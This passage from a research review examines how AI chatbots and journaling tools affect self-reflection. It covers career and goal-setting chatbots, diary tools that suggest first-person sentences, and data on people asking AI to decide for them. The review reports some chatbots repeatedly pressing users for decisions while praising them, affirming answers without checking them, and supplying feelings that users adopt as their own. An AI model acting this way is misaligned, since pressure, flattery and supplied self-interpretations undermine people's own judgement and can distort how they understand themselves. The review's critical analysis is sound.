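The chatbot's repeated demands for decisions were associated with a worse outcome. Each activity required participants to choose something, such as a goal or a strategy. The form asked for each decision once and accepted whatever people typed. In the larger run, the chatbot demanded a decision about ten times per person, and when someone didn't choose, it almost always asked again.

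In one exchange, the chatbot asked a participant who wanted better-paid work whether it would be best to reach out for advice or apply for lots of jobs. The participant said both. The chatbot agreed and asked which they would realistically try first. The participant guessed that they would reach out first, maybe next week.

Participants answered 1,145 decision demands, and in about 15% of cases they did something other than decide, such as combining the options or saying they didn't know. After the chatbot asked again, 55% of these exchanges ended in a commitment. These commitments averaged 3.82 on the five-point certainty scale, about half a point lower than other commitments. In one exchange in nine, the person responded by describing obstacles or frustration. The chatbot's requests were often not neutral, since 45% of them came with praise in the same turn.

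People who received more decision demands over the four days reported more career doubt at the end. The association was moderate. Someone who received one standard deviation more demands than average had about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt (β = .25, 95% CI .14 to .36). The analysis covered 107 people and adjusted for age, gender and how doubtful they were before the programme. The association remained after also adjusting for how many messages they wrote and how long they spent.

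Nobody randomly assigned the demands to decide, so we can't be sure they made people doubt their decisions. Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, predicts that they would, because it holds that people are less attached to choices they make under pressure. But the chatbot asked again when a person hesitated, so an indecisive person would receive more demands and might also end up with more doubts whatever the chatbot did. Adjusting for earlier doubt only partly solves this, because someone might have had no doubts about becoming an accountant until the second day, when they had to think about the exams.

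This association also calls for caution because it was the only one of 32 that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. It fell by about half (to β = .13) when they left out the third day, which had the most demands. In the student run, where the chatbot made fewer than half as many demands, the association was weaker and not statistically significant (β = .10, with 51 people). Before looking at the final survey, the researchers had also predicted in writing that people who faced more demands would still have more career options open and would feel more torn by other people's advice. The data clearly did not support the first prediction, and support for the second was too weak to confirm it.

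Repeated demands predicted doubt less strongly than total demands did, and the association was not statistically significant (β = .12). This result is hard to interpret because both explanations predict a stronger association for repeated demands. If being pressed after hesitating causes doubt, the number of repeated demands should predict it best. Repeated demands should also have been the better predictor if the whole pattern came from indecisive people prompting the chatbot to ask again. Repeats were much rarer than first requests, so the estimate may be too imprecise to support either explanation.

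Nepal and colleagues describe decision pressure as a possible explanation, which seems fair. Researchers could easily test it by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that accepts "I'm not sure" or to one that asks again. But decision pressure would not explain the whole result. It was not linked to lower commitment (if anything, people who faced more demands reported making slightly more commitments), and no other behaviour the researchers counted explained the remaining gaps.

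Soh and colleagues suggested that people feel more ownership of their reflections when they write alone. The audit offers a possible reason. Decades of experiments have found that people treat talking machines as if they were people, for example by being polite to them. Failing to answer a chatbot can therefore feel like refusing a person, in a way that leaving a box half empty on a form does not. Every participant in the chatbot group had this experience, so counting how often the chatbot did one thing or another could not reveal the effect of that experience.

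What participants said during a session was also a poor guide to how they felt later. They tended to sound more certain in the last turn of a session than in the first (4.32 against 4.11), but they finished the programme slightly more doubtful than the people who had used the form.

### A coach that made people feel accountable

A chatbot might help people who already know what they want to do, if they respond to it as though it were waiting for an answer. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults, mostly in the UK and the US, to three groups. Everyone set three career goals for the coming month. One group typed in their goals with no help. Another first had to spend at least 20 minutes answering five written prompts about their background, what energised them, their priorities,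 upcoming constraints and possible goals. The third group covered similar ground in a conversation of about 22 minutes with "Leon", a coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

Two weeks later, participants rated their progress from 1 to 7. The average was 3.45 for people with the AI coach, 3.34 for those with the written questionnaire and 3.02 for those with no support. The AI coach group's ratings were 0.33 standard deviations higher than those of the group with no support, a statistically significant difference. The questionnaire group's ratings were 0.24 standard deviations higher than with no support, but this difference was not significant (p = .076).

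These results don't establish that the AI coach works and the questionnaire doesn't. Compared directly, they differed by only 0.08 standard deviations in the coach's favor (p = .54), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.35 and about 110 people in each group. The coach could have a modest advantage or a slight disadvantage, but the trial provides no good evidence of either.

The coach did make people feel more accountable, meaning they felt they would have to answer to someone for what they did. Their accountability scores were 0.43 standard deviations higher than those of the questionnaire group. All three groups scored similarly on self-concordance, which is how far people pursue a goal because they enjoy or value it rather than because of pressure or guilt. Schimpf and colleagues suggest there was little room for improvement because everyone had chosen their own goals.

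People who talked with the coach felt more accountable for their goals, but those goals were no more self-concordant than the goals in the other groups. A conversation about priorities might have been expected to lead people to goals they cared about more. Self-concordance is related to authorship, although someone can value a goal without having weighed the reasons for it.

The paper's title attributes the progress to accountability, but the evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers used mediation analysis, which tests whether a treatment affects an outcome through an intermediate factor. They estimated how much more accountable people felt with the coach than with the questionnaire, and how much more progress people reported when they felt more accountable. Multiplying the two estimates gave an indirect effect of 0.15 points on the seven-point progress scale (95%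 confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31).

But the researchers randomly assigned only the coach, not how accountable people felt. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and get more done, so the two could be associated even if accountability had no effect. There was also no clear overall difference in progress between the coach and the questionnaire for accountability to explain. Progress did differ between the coach and no support, but accountability did not significantly explain that difference. The coach invited people to check in later, and a form could do much the same by telling people that someone will ask about their goals in two weeks.

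People who used the coach also wrote much more specific goals. On a scale from 0 to 4, a language model that wasn't told which group each goal came from rated theirs 2.04 on average, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire group. But they worked out these goals with the coach, so the scores reflect its contribution as well as theirs and don't show whether they would set more specific goals alone a month later.

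The analysis also covers only 323 of the 517 people. The researchers removed 89 for failing attention checks, and another 105 did not return after two weeks. Dropout was about equal across the groups, but different kinds of people may have left each one. For example, people who found the form tedious might have left one group, while people who disliked talking to a machine might have left another. Those who remained in each group may therefore have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

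### Student journals, exams and mindfulness

The other studies are less informative about self-reflection, either because they lacked a fair comparison or because they measured something else.

In *Designing a mobile chatbot-based learning journaling system for intrinsic motivation and engagement* (Scheu, Loeffler and Maedche, 2026), students at a German university kept a journal about their studies for 22 days. Everyone used the same app with the same prompts, and 179 students finished the main part of the study. Half of the students could also call on an AI assistant after drafting an answer. It summarised the draft, asked a follow-up question and then offered two or three rewritten versions in the first person. Half of the students, some with the assistant and some without, took a short course with examples of good entries that people had written in advance.

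Access to the assistant did not make students enjoy journaling more, while the course raised their enjoyment a little. Both led to longer entries. In a typical answer, students with only the assistant wrote 71 characters, those with only the course wrote 79, and those with neither wrote 51. These gains are small, about three or four words, and their meaning is unclear. Students could submit one of the assistant's versions as their own, and its replies were always longer than the student's draft in the researchers' tests. Scheu and colleagues also note that length does not show how deeply anyone reflected.

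The comparison was fairer than most because only the assistant differed between the two groups of students. But the app offered everyone an AI summary of their last five entries, so even the students without the assistant had some help from AI. Only 56% of the students with the assistant used it again after the introductory session.

Twelve weeks after the journaling ended, students' average rating of how often they planned, monitored and evaluated their own learning had risen from 3.47 to 3.77. It rose by about 0.3 both among students with the assistant and among those with neither kind of help, so the assistant does not seem to have contributed. Journaling may not have caused the rise either, because the follow-up fell at a different point in the academic year and no group went without the app for comparison.

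Two earlier experiments tested what students could do without AI, but the test was a course exam. *Supporting Self-Reflection at Scale with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments, run in 2023, in which computer science students looked back over an assignment with a chatbot that used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, models now long out of date. In the first experiment, with 145 students, those who reflected with the chatbot scored 57% on an exam two weeks later, against 54% for those who did not reflect. The second compared the chatbot with a form with three open questions and with rereading lecture slides. Students who used the form scored 68%, those who used the chatbot 67% and those who reread the slides 62%.

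The paper's abstract presents both results as improvements, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = .10 and p = .39). The second experiment was also small, since only 112 of the 1,068 students on the course chose to follow the link to a reflection exercise, and they were probably among the more motivated. Still, it compared the chatbot fairly with a form, and the chatbot again showed no advantage.

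The conversations also show that a chatbot meant to prompt reflection can easily start teaching instead. It often told students that their answer was right and then explained the point more fully than they had. One student liked that it "reiterated what I said with a better explanation". But research on self-explanation suggests that people learn by explaining things themselves, and the chatbot did part of that explaining for them. Kumar and colleagues did not check how often the chatbot was correct when it told students they were right.

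*Large Language Model Agents for Improving Engagement with Behavior Change Interventions* (Kumar, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that asked people to reflect on what they had learned about mindfulness and plan when to practise. Among 502 people who took part in a single session, those who used it said they were more likely to practise in future. In a three-week study with 54 people and a newer model, the reflection chatbot made no significant difference to how often they started or finished the exercises, though a friendly chatbot that gave information did increase practice. The studies do show that people who intend to practise more at the end of a session may not do so. Neither study included written reflection, so they cannot show whether a chatbot works better.

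Wen and Ma (2026) found more encouraging results in a study of 111 Chinese university students, presented in the conference poster *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*. Students who worked through their values with an AI became clearer about them and felt more authentic and more in control of their lives. But a written questionnaire did more to improve wise reasoning, which includes recognising the limits of one's own knowledge and considering other people's points of view. The poster's abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much weight either finding deserves. If the pattern is real, people who feel clearer about their values after talking with an AI could easily mistake that clarity for better reasoning.

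Some researchers instead have the same people reflect alone first and then with a chatbot. This is cheap, but it favours the chatbot, because people have already had one attempt at the problem and might have got further the second time even without it.

### After the chatbot has gone

None of these studies included an unaided test of how well people could reflect on a new problem.

| Study | What the chatbot was compared with | Outcomes | Unaided test of reflection? |
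|---|---|---|---|
| Soh and colleagues | Near-identical written form | Questionnaires on career plans and wellbeing, up to a month later | No |
| Schimpf and colleagues | Written questionnaire; no support | Self-rated progress after two weeks | No |
| Scheu and colleagues | Same journal without the assistant | Enjoyment, length of entries, self-rated study habits | No |
| Kumar and colleagues, classroom | No reflection; written form; lecture slides | Exam after two weeks | No, the exam tested course knowledge |
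| Kumar and colleagues, mindfulness | No reflection chatbot | Intentions and practice | No |
| Wen and Ma | Written questionnaire | Clarity about values, authenticity, agency, wise reasoning | None reported |

Soh and colleagues already contacted their participants a month later, and could easily have asked them to spend fifteen minutes writing, without the chatbot, about a decision unrelated to their careers. Researchers in the classroom experiments ran a similar test with course material. They took the chatbot away, waited two weeks and gave everyone the same exam.

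A month after the programme, Soh and colleagues' chatbot users reported exploring a wider range of careers, which is the closest thing to evidence about reflective capacity. The conversations may have got them into the habit of asking themselves what else they might do, or they may have still been looking because, after four days of being asked to choose, they had not settled on anything they wanted.

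## When an AI helps write the journal, whose interpretation is it?

The career chatbot in the last section mostly asked questions and restated what people had told it. Journaling tools often do more. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviews 45 systems that use language models to help people track and manage their emotions. Thirteen of them are for journaling, and five of those help with the writing itself.

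Suppose the nurse from the earlier example writes three lines in her journal, saying that she dropped a tray at the end of her shift, nobody said anything, and she sat in the car for twenty minutes before driving home. An AI could respond in at least six ways, which the table lists from least to most interpretive.

| What the AI does | What it might write | What the reply assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | "What were you thinking about in the car?" | The time in the car matters |
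| Chooses a prompt from her data | "You slept five hours last night. How was the shift?" | Sleep may be relevant |
| Summarises | "You had a hard shift and needed time to recover." | The shift was hard, and the wait was a recovery |
| Finds a pattern | "This is the third time you've stayed in the car after work." | The three evenings are alike |
| Suggests her next sentence | "I felt invisible." | How she felt |
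| Names a motive | "You want someone to see how much you give." | Why she felt it |

The order is only rough, because wording also matters. The question "Why do you always blame yourself?" contains more interpretation than a careful summary would.

### Asking questions

Some of the first journaling tools built on language models mainly asked questions. MindfulDiary, from 2024, held short conversations with psychiatric patients about their day. In a four-week study, 28 patients with depression kept fuller records with its help, and their psychiatrists found the records helped them empathise with the patients. ExploreSelf, from the same year, generated questions about a personal difficulty, and its 19 participants liked being able to choose which ones to follow. The models behind both tools are now long out of date, and neither study had a comparison group that wrote without an AI.

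*Actor's Note* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer journaling tool for actors, who write in the voice of a character they are rehearsing. The AI reads the script and offers three questions at a time, such as which small habits reveal the character's personality. Actors can edit or skip the questions, and the AI never writes any of the entry. Twenty-nine actors took part in a 14-day crossover trial, in which each spent part of the time with the questions and part writing freely as usual. They found it easier to start and keep writing with the questions, and said the tool enriched their exploration of the character.

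Even a question can direct someone's attention. In a one-week pilot with eight actors, one said they had not realised how central a character's uncle was until a question made them look for it. About half the group warned that basic "why" questions asked close to a performance could unsettle an actor's choices.

The nurse can be wrong about whether she resents her colleagues, while an actor who decides that a character resents his uncle can hardly be wrong if the script allows it. The trial is therefore better evidence that questions get people writing than that they lead people to accurate conclusions about themselves.

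### Working from the person's own records

An AI can also base its questions on records of someone's life. In *MindScape Study*, Nepal, Pillai and colleagues (2024) gave 20 college students a phone app for eight weeks. The app used the phone's sensors to estimate how much they slept, moved and talked to people, and where they spent their time. A language model turned this information into journal prompts and four short messages a day. One message described a student's morning as including some chitchat as well as screen time.

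The students' anxiety and depression scores fell by about a quarter of a point a week, but without a comparison group it is unclear whether the app caused the drop. Most students (85%) said that, at least sometimes, prompts based on their data led them to reflect more deeply than generic prompts did. They referred more to personal experiences and relationships after the data-based prompts, and used more emotional language after the generic ones. So the choice of prompt influenced what they reflected on before they had interpreted anything.

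Prompts like these can add evidence, and reflection seems most likely to improve people's beliefs when it draws on new evidence. The nurse may have forgotten that she slept badly before each of her worst shifts. The AI still chose sleep from everything the phone recorded, but she can look at the record and judge for herself whether sleep explains those shifts.

A summary can also add interpretation, as the career chatbot's restatements may have done, and the addition is easy to miss because the whole summary seems to come from the person who wrote the entry. Finding patterns across many entries takes even more interpretation. For *Encountering Generative AI*, Kvietkute and Ness (2025) interviewed sixteen people aged 20 to 25 in Norway who regularly used ChatGPT for reflective or emotionally meaningful purposes. One had pasted in a 5,000-word account of their life and asked whether their patterns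 made sense. Others asked why they always fell for unavailable partners, or whether something in their childhood could explain their current reactions.

Many of them described benefits. They could tell ChatGPT things that felt too delicate to tell another person, and one compared it to a mix of diary and therapist. It reassured them, made their worries seem more normal and sometimes interrupted rumination. One person said it had revealed patterns they hadn't noticed and added, "even if some links were a stretch, it made me think". For this person, an interpretation could be useful even if it was wrong, because it gave them something to test.

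They had doubts as well. One pointed out that ChatGPT always tries to find links, "even when they might not be there". This is a serious problem for anyone looking for patterns, because asking a chatbot why you always do something invites it to accept that you do. Someone who asks why they always fall for unavailable people may get a thoughtful explanation even if three of the five people they fell for were available.

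Kvietkute and Ness distinguish between consulting ChatGPT and outsourcing a decision to it, and place most participants in between. Some asked it to set out the arguments and then decided for themselves. Another admitted that they sometimes just did what it said because that was easier than thinking everything through. The researchers worry that consulting could gradually turn into outsourcing through habit, but they interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe whether it did. They also recruited only people who already used ChatGPT to reflect, which leaves out anyone who had tried it and found it useless or upsetting.

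### Suggesting the next sentence

When an AI suggests sentences for a diary, its words appear in the first person alongside the writer's own. In *DiaryMate*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) gave 24 science and technology students in South Korea an online diary to use for ten days, in which they could accept such sentences with a click. The students could type in a few keywords or just press a button, and a Korean language model, also now long out of date, would suggest up to five sentences.

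The students asked for suggestions 932 times and inserted a sentence 434 times, or about twice per entry. Some of these sentences described events, such as having to take another shower. Others expressed feelings or drew lessons, and in one the writer felt stupid and regretted being so emotional.

Some students said the suggestions had changed what they thought they felt. One started with her own thoughts and emotions, but after reading the AI's suggestions, she said, "I forgot my feelings and followed what AI said". Another reread her entries and found that they sometimes read like someone else's story. These accounts come from interviews with 20 of the students, so they show that people can adopt an AI's emotional framing but not how often they do.

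The suggestions also interrupted people. One student stopped thinking while the sentences appeared on the screen, and another wanted to explore something further when the AI began suggesting ways to end the entry.

But the students also found the suggestions useful, and some said that comparing the suggestions with their own feelings helped them reflect. Students who asked for more next-sentence suggestions tended to write longer entries (r = .58), but the number of sentences they inserted was not clearly related to length. Reading the suggestions may have given them more to say, or people who write long entries may have more occasions to ask for help.

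### Naming feelings and motives

*Augmentiary* describes a tool that adds new interpretations to a diary entry. The user picks one of five perspectives, such as realistic or growth-oriented, and one of five tones. GPT-4o then finds passages it can reinterpret and rewrites the entry in the first person. In one example, someone feels lost after a day of readings and deadlines, and the rewritten entry has them wondering whether this is what perseverance looks like.

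Eight regular diarists in their twenties tried the tool for three days. They tended to accept additions that matched what they had meant and reject those that got the facts wrong or did not sound like them. But they accepted some that changed their perspective. One kept a line about feeling proud of how they had changed, and said that reading it had influenced them.

Three participants who reviewed the rewritten entries and chose what to keep saw the result as their own story, while two who barely engaged with the tool struggled to see it that way. This may explain why many people in the earlier study of first-person rewrites took the text as advice from outside. With so few diarists, it is hard to tell whether choosing what to keep made the text feel like theirs or whether they took more care over entries that already mattered to them.

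Another approach is to offer several interpretations that disagree. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *InnerPond*, asked 17 young adults who were deciding between two careers to create a set of inner voices with an AI. The idea comes from a theory in which the self consists of many positions, such as a creative self and a fearful self, that talk to each other. Each voice became a chatbot, shown as a lotus leaf on a pond. Participants could arrange the leaves, watch the voices talk and join in. The designers first imagined the voices arguing in a group chat, but dropped the idea because it implied that one voice had to win.

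Some participants moved from reacting to outside pressure towards asking which career fitted them. Jeon and colleagues built the tool to explore an idea, not to measure whether it works. One likely advantage is that people find it easier to disagree with an interpretation when it is one of several. But the tool is built on a theory of what a person is like. If the nurse's "fearful self" speaks fluently about losing her pension, she may conclude that she is hesitating out of fear, when her actual reason is that she read the clinic's contract and found it worse.

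### How a suggestion becomes a self-description

Part of the explanation may be that AI-written sentences are easy to read. In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when they could read it easily. A polished sentence about the nurse's feelings might likewise seem truer to her, especially beside her own half-finished notes.

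An AI's suggestions may also seem authoritative. Some students in the DiaryMate study reasoned that people had written the text the model learned from, so its sentences reflected how real people would react. One entered her own thoughts as keywords to find out whether they were common. But a language model's suggestions don't measure how common a reaction is. And even if most nurses would feel hurt when nobody mentioned the tray, this nurse may have been glad.

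Perhaps the most important reason is that people can't easily check claims about their own feelings. The nurse knows whether she dropped the tray, but she has only her memory of the evening to tell her whether she felt invisible, and the suggestion may influence that memory. The diarists who used Augmentiary seem to have had the same difficulty. They rejected additions that distorted events, but at least one accepted a feeling of pride that the AI had introduced.

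The diary can then become misleading evidence. As an earlier section suggested, the nurse can test her ideas about herself by rereading what she wrote last spring, but only if the entries record what she thought at the time. If an AI supplied "I felt invisible" in March and she finds the sentence in October, she may take it as independent support for the same interpretation. One student in the DiaryMate study avoided this problem by putting the AI's sentences in quotation marks, which a journaling app could easily do automatically.

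### Does thinking it over protect people?

Research on feedback suggests that thinking carefully about a wrong interpretation does not always keep people from adopting it. *When and Why the Self-Concept Changes in Response to Self-Relevant Feedback* (Brotzeller, 2026) includes six studies on the self-concept, which means everything a person believes about themselves. These studies were first published in 2025 as *I Think, Therefore I Change*.

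In the first five studies, 2,422 people rated themselves on qualities such as their general knowledge or how healthily they lived. They took a test or filled in a questionnaire, received a score and rated themselves again. People who said they had reflected more on the feedback changed their ratings more. On average, each additional point on a reflection scale from 0 to 5 went with 0.15 points more change on a scale from 0 to 8.

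In one of these studies, participants received fake scores unrelated to their performance. Their ratings of their own spatial ability then changed by an average of 0.76 points on a nine-point scale. Some of that change may be noise, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice and the study had no group without feedback.

The sixth study was an experiment with 1,149 people. Everyone solved puzzles about gear wheels and geometric shapes and learned whether each answer was right. Half then spent a few minutes writing answers to questions such as what insights they had gained. The rest memorised word lists, which left them little chance to reflect. Self-ratings changed by 0.76 points on a six-point scale in the reflection group and 0.64 in the other, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.28).

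The small difference may not come entirely from reflection. People in the second group still had to remember a list of words while they rated themselves again, so they may have been more likely to repeat their first answer. The feedback in that experiment was also accurate, so changing one's mind was often sensible.

All of the feedback came from tests and questionnaires, and nobody has established that an AI's interpretation of someone's motives has the same effect. But the findings give reason to doubt that asking people to reflect on an AI's interpretation will be enough to protect them from it, because reflection may make them absorb the interpretation more fully, whether or not it is correct.

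Criticism may have more influence than praise. In four studies with 1,438 people, *Exploring Asymmetries in Self-Concept Change After Discrepant Feedback* (Brotzeller and Gollwitzer, 2024) found that people's self-concepts changed more after feedback that was worse than they expected than after feedback that was better. If the same is true of feedback from chatbots, one blunt remark that the nurse resents her colleagues could change how she sees herself more than several evenings of flattery.

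Being able to argue back may help people keep their own interpretation. In an older experiment, feedback that contradicted people's view of themselves changed their self-ratings when they had no chance to refute it. Those who had the chance generally took it, and their ratings then changed very little. But people can also argue back against criticism that is correct.

Tan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Same Stories, Different Journeys*, designed JobMate, a tool that gives people this opportunity. It turns job seekers' posts on the Chinese social network RedNote into chatbots, each based on one person's experience. The chatbot asks about the user's situation and comments on their abilities and which careers might suit them. Users can compare what it says with the original post. In a study of 24 university students, some used JobMate and the others browsed RedNote as usual.

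JobMate's users accepted some of these comments and challenged or revised others, often stating constraints and priorities they had not made explicit before. This is promising because a wrong interpretation can be useful if it prompts someone to explain why it is wrong. The study was small and the two conditions differed in many ways, so it does not show that the chance to object caused the difference. It may also be easier to object to claims about careers than about motives, because a student knows whether she can move to Shanghai, while the nurse may not know whether she wants to be noticed.

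Tan and colleagues recommend that tools clearly separate what people wrote from what the AI inferred, and help users correct those inferences. The Reflective Agency Framework, discussed in a later section, sets out similar principles for journaling apps.

### Finding words or replacing feelings

Borrowed words can also help people say what they already felt. A student in the DiaryMate study who fed street cats received a suggested sentence about hoping they would live long and healthy lives, and realised she had been thinking the same thing. An Augmentiary diarist said the AI had offered words "I actually wanted to use but couldn't think of". People have always borrowed words from novels, songs and friends, and someone who struggles to name emotions may gain a lot from seeing five suggestions.

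*Knowing oneself with and through AI* gives a philosophical version of this reply. Diarists shape a story about themselves as they write, rather than just copying down one that already exists. A chatbot can help shape it by asking questions and offering interpretations, somewhat as another person would in conversation. If this is right, the nurse may have had no definite feeling in the car, only a mixture of tiredness and annoyance that could reasonably have become several different stories.

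The reply is convincing in some cases, but a feeling of recognition does not show which ones. The student who recognised her thought about the cats was probably right, since she already cared for them as a volunteer. But someone who adopts a feeling that the AI introduced might also feel that they had found the right words. A later section discusses whether people can make such a feeling their own.

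An experiment could help show whether a journaling tool expresses people's own interpretations or replaces them. First, 200 nurses would each record a short voice note about how they felt after a shift. The tool would then randomly offer half of them sentences about feeling hurt and the other half sentences about feeling relieved. If the tool only helps people express what they already felt, nurses should accept the sentences that fit their voice notes and reject the others, so about the same number in each group should describe hurt in their diaries. If 70 of the 100 nurses offered the "hurt" sentences describe hurt, compared with 30 of the 100 offered the "relieved" ones, the suggestions are replacing many nurses' own accounts.

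Recording a voice note might make people commit to an answer and resist the AI's suggestions, so some of the nurses should skip that step. The researchers should also return a few weeks later, because a suggestion could change how someone feels about an event or only how they write about it that evening. They could ask each nurse to describe the shift again without the AI and to give other examples of the same feeling. A nurse who has found the right words should be able to say when else she felt invisible, and when she expected to but didn't. The researchers could also check her account against what she does next. If she really wants someone to notice her work, a few weeks of sincere thanks from her manager should make the clinic job less tempting.

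## Do people ask AI to help them think, or to decide for them?

In most of the studies described so far, researchers decided how the AI would respond to people's reflections. At home, people type whatever they like into a general-purpose chatbot, and they can ask for an answer as easily as for help with their thinking.

### How common is personal reflection?

Personal reflection makes up a small share of chatbot use. In 2025 Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these topics made up 3.2% of the conversations collected from American ChatGPT users.

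Broader definitions give higher figures. OpenAI classifies 11% of ChatGPT use as "expressing", which includes play as well as reflection. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. About a quarter of these requests concerned careers, and 12% concerned relationships.

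ChatGPT use also seems to be getting more personal. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), work-related messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts declined steadily between July 2024 and December 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, the share that combined a personal disclosure with a concrete request grew to at least a fifth.

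Counting conversations by topic probably misses some reflection. If the nurse from the earlier example asks for a resignation letter before she has decided to resign, a classifier may well label the conversation as writing. The topic also doesn't show whether she wanted help deciding or wanted the chatbot to decide for her.

### Four ways to ask for an answer

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by whether people hand over the judgement. It defines oracle use as asking an AI to supply the interpretation, judgement, decision or wording on a subjective personal matter. The paper distinguishes four tasks, two about what people believe and two about what they do. Each task has an oracle role and an alternative in which the AI gives information or technical help and the person does the rest. The table shows how the nurse might ask for each.

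| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I keep putting off the clinic's application form?" | Contextualizer: "What are common reasons for putting off a job application?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Is it selfish to leave in the middle of winter?" | Deliberator: "How might my colleagues and my family each see it if I left in winter?" |
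| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I take the clinic job?" | Strategist: "What could I do besides staying or leaving?" |
| Writing | Ghostwriter: "Write my manager a resignation letter." | Editor: "Here's my resignation letter. Can you make it warmer?" |

The roles classify requests, whatever happens afterward. If the nurse asks whether to take the clinic job, the chatbot may reply with a question, or she may spend an hour arguing with its answer. If she asks for a list of options, she may take the first one. The stakes also vary within a role, since asking a chatbot to plan your evening and asking it whether to leave your partner both count as oracle use.

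Cheng and colleagues excluded messages in which people only describe their feelings or use the AI as a journal, because the message alone doesn't show whether the writer wants advice. This leaves out much of the use relevant to self-reflection. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), a Reddit user describes giving ChatGPT daily notes about their treatment and getting back a record that brings out the main themes and "shows a more positive side of me". The AI is interpreting this person's life, which a count of explicit requests could easily miss.

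### How often people ask for one

Cheng and colleagues counted these requests by having a language model assign each message to one of the eight roles or to none. The model's labels agreed with two human experts' labels about as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappas of about .65 to .7).

They first applied it to public prompts from two collections. WildChat contributed 60,376 prompts that people sent to ChatGPT between February 2023 and May 2024, all with some personal or subjective element. ThoughtTrace contributed 8,526 prompts from 2026. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fitted any of the eight roles, since most were factual questions, creative writing or background information.

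Among those that did fit, the share of requests that were oracle use depended heavily on the task. It was over 90% when people wanted to understand or judge something, about 45% when they were choosing what to do, and a little over half for writing.

The 90% figure may partly reflect how people normally talk. Someone who wants to know whether a friend is upset will ask just that, and few people would think to ask for several possible readings of a text message. People ask their friends the same blunt questions, and those friends can say they don't know and ask for more detail.

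The paper reports that oracle use rose between 2023 and 2026, but the public data can show a trend only up to May 2024 because ThoughtTrace is a single snapshot. In WildChat, requests to interpret and to judge grew as a share of personal questions, while the share of requests for possible strategies shrank.

The evidence for later years comes from 52 American users of ChatGPT or Claude, who donated 140,834 messages dating from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of their personal questions that were oracle requests rose fairly steadily over time (r = .80 between the share and the date), though this correlation doesn't measure the size of the rise. As a share of all messages, oracle use went from 7.3% in the first three months to 13.0% in the last, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = .11). The 7.3% is also very unreliable, because it represents six of only 82 messages,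 sent by three people.

A comparison within the last two years uses far more data. Between September 2024 and August 2026, the odds that a message asked the AI for a judgement rose by about 49% a year in conversations about work and learning, and by 31% a year in those about relationships. Requests for decisions became more common for work but not for relationships. Ghostwriting requests became less common in both, and their odds fell by more than half each year in conversations about relationships. These donors seem to have moved from asking for wording towards asking what to think, which is closer to letting the AI reflect for them.

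The participants were unusual, however, because Cheng and colleagues recruited only people who regularly used AI for personal matters and had held more than 50 conversations with it. Of the 139 who qualified, 87 never completed the study, and people who won't upload their chat history may ask AI different questions. The models also changed a lot over the period, so people may have asked for more judgements because the answers got better.

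### What users thought they were doing

Before uploading their histories, the donors reported which of the eight roles they had used AI for and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common role. As a group, they ranked asking AI to decide for them fourth, although it was the most common. They ranked the deliberator role second, but it was second to last.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that people don't realise how much they use AI as an oracle. This is probably partly true, but the survey's wording may have exaggerated the gap. It described the deliberator role as helping "me get more information to make a judgment". A nurse who had looked up the clinic's pay scale could fairly say she had used AI this way, but the language model would have classed her message as a factual question and left it out. People may also remember the whole conversation rather than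 the request. If the nurse asked "Should I take it?" and then argued with the answer for twenty minutes, she might reasonably remember using the AI to think.

After seeing charts of their own use, 35 of the 52 people expressed surprise. One said they "felt a little gross" at how often they had asked the AI what to do. Another noticed that they handed decisions to the AI when stressed or facing big choices, and worked things out for themselves once life calmed down. If this is common, people may do the least reflecting of their own on the decisions that matter most to them.

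But most donors did not plan to change this habit. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI as an oracle, and 7 wanted to use AI for more things. About half thought they already used it the right amount. When asked how an AI should respond to their personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help reaching their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards help, and 6 leaned towards direction.

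The charts may also have influenced these reactions, because they labelled oracle use "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself". The researchers chose simple wording and tried not to suggest that either was bad, but few people would be proud of a high score on the first. Nobody checked whether the donors behaved differently afterwards.

### Do people ask more of an AI than of a person?

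Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to accept a job offer or contact an old friend. They told some participants, chosen at random, that they were talking to an AI, and told others that they were talking to another participant. Everyone actually talked to one of three recent language models, and the models in the second group had instructions to act like a person.

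People asked for an answer in 20.0% of their messages to a partner presented as an AI and 11.1% of their messages to one presented as human. Because assignment was random, the gap came from differences between the conditions, which varied both what people believed about their partner and how the partner wrote. Only the first message isolates the effect of belief, because people sent it before getting a reply. The difference in first messages was small and not statistically significant (29.7% against 26.4%, p = .40), so the overall gap may come more from the AI's replies than from people's expectations of it. An assistant that keeps offering solutions may lead people to ask for more of them.

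People also often ask each other for answers. About half of the participants who thought they were talking to a stranger did so at least once. Participants asked the open AI for answers more often, but they changed their minds about the decision by about the same amount in both groups.

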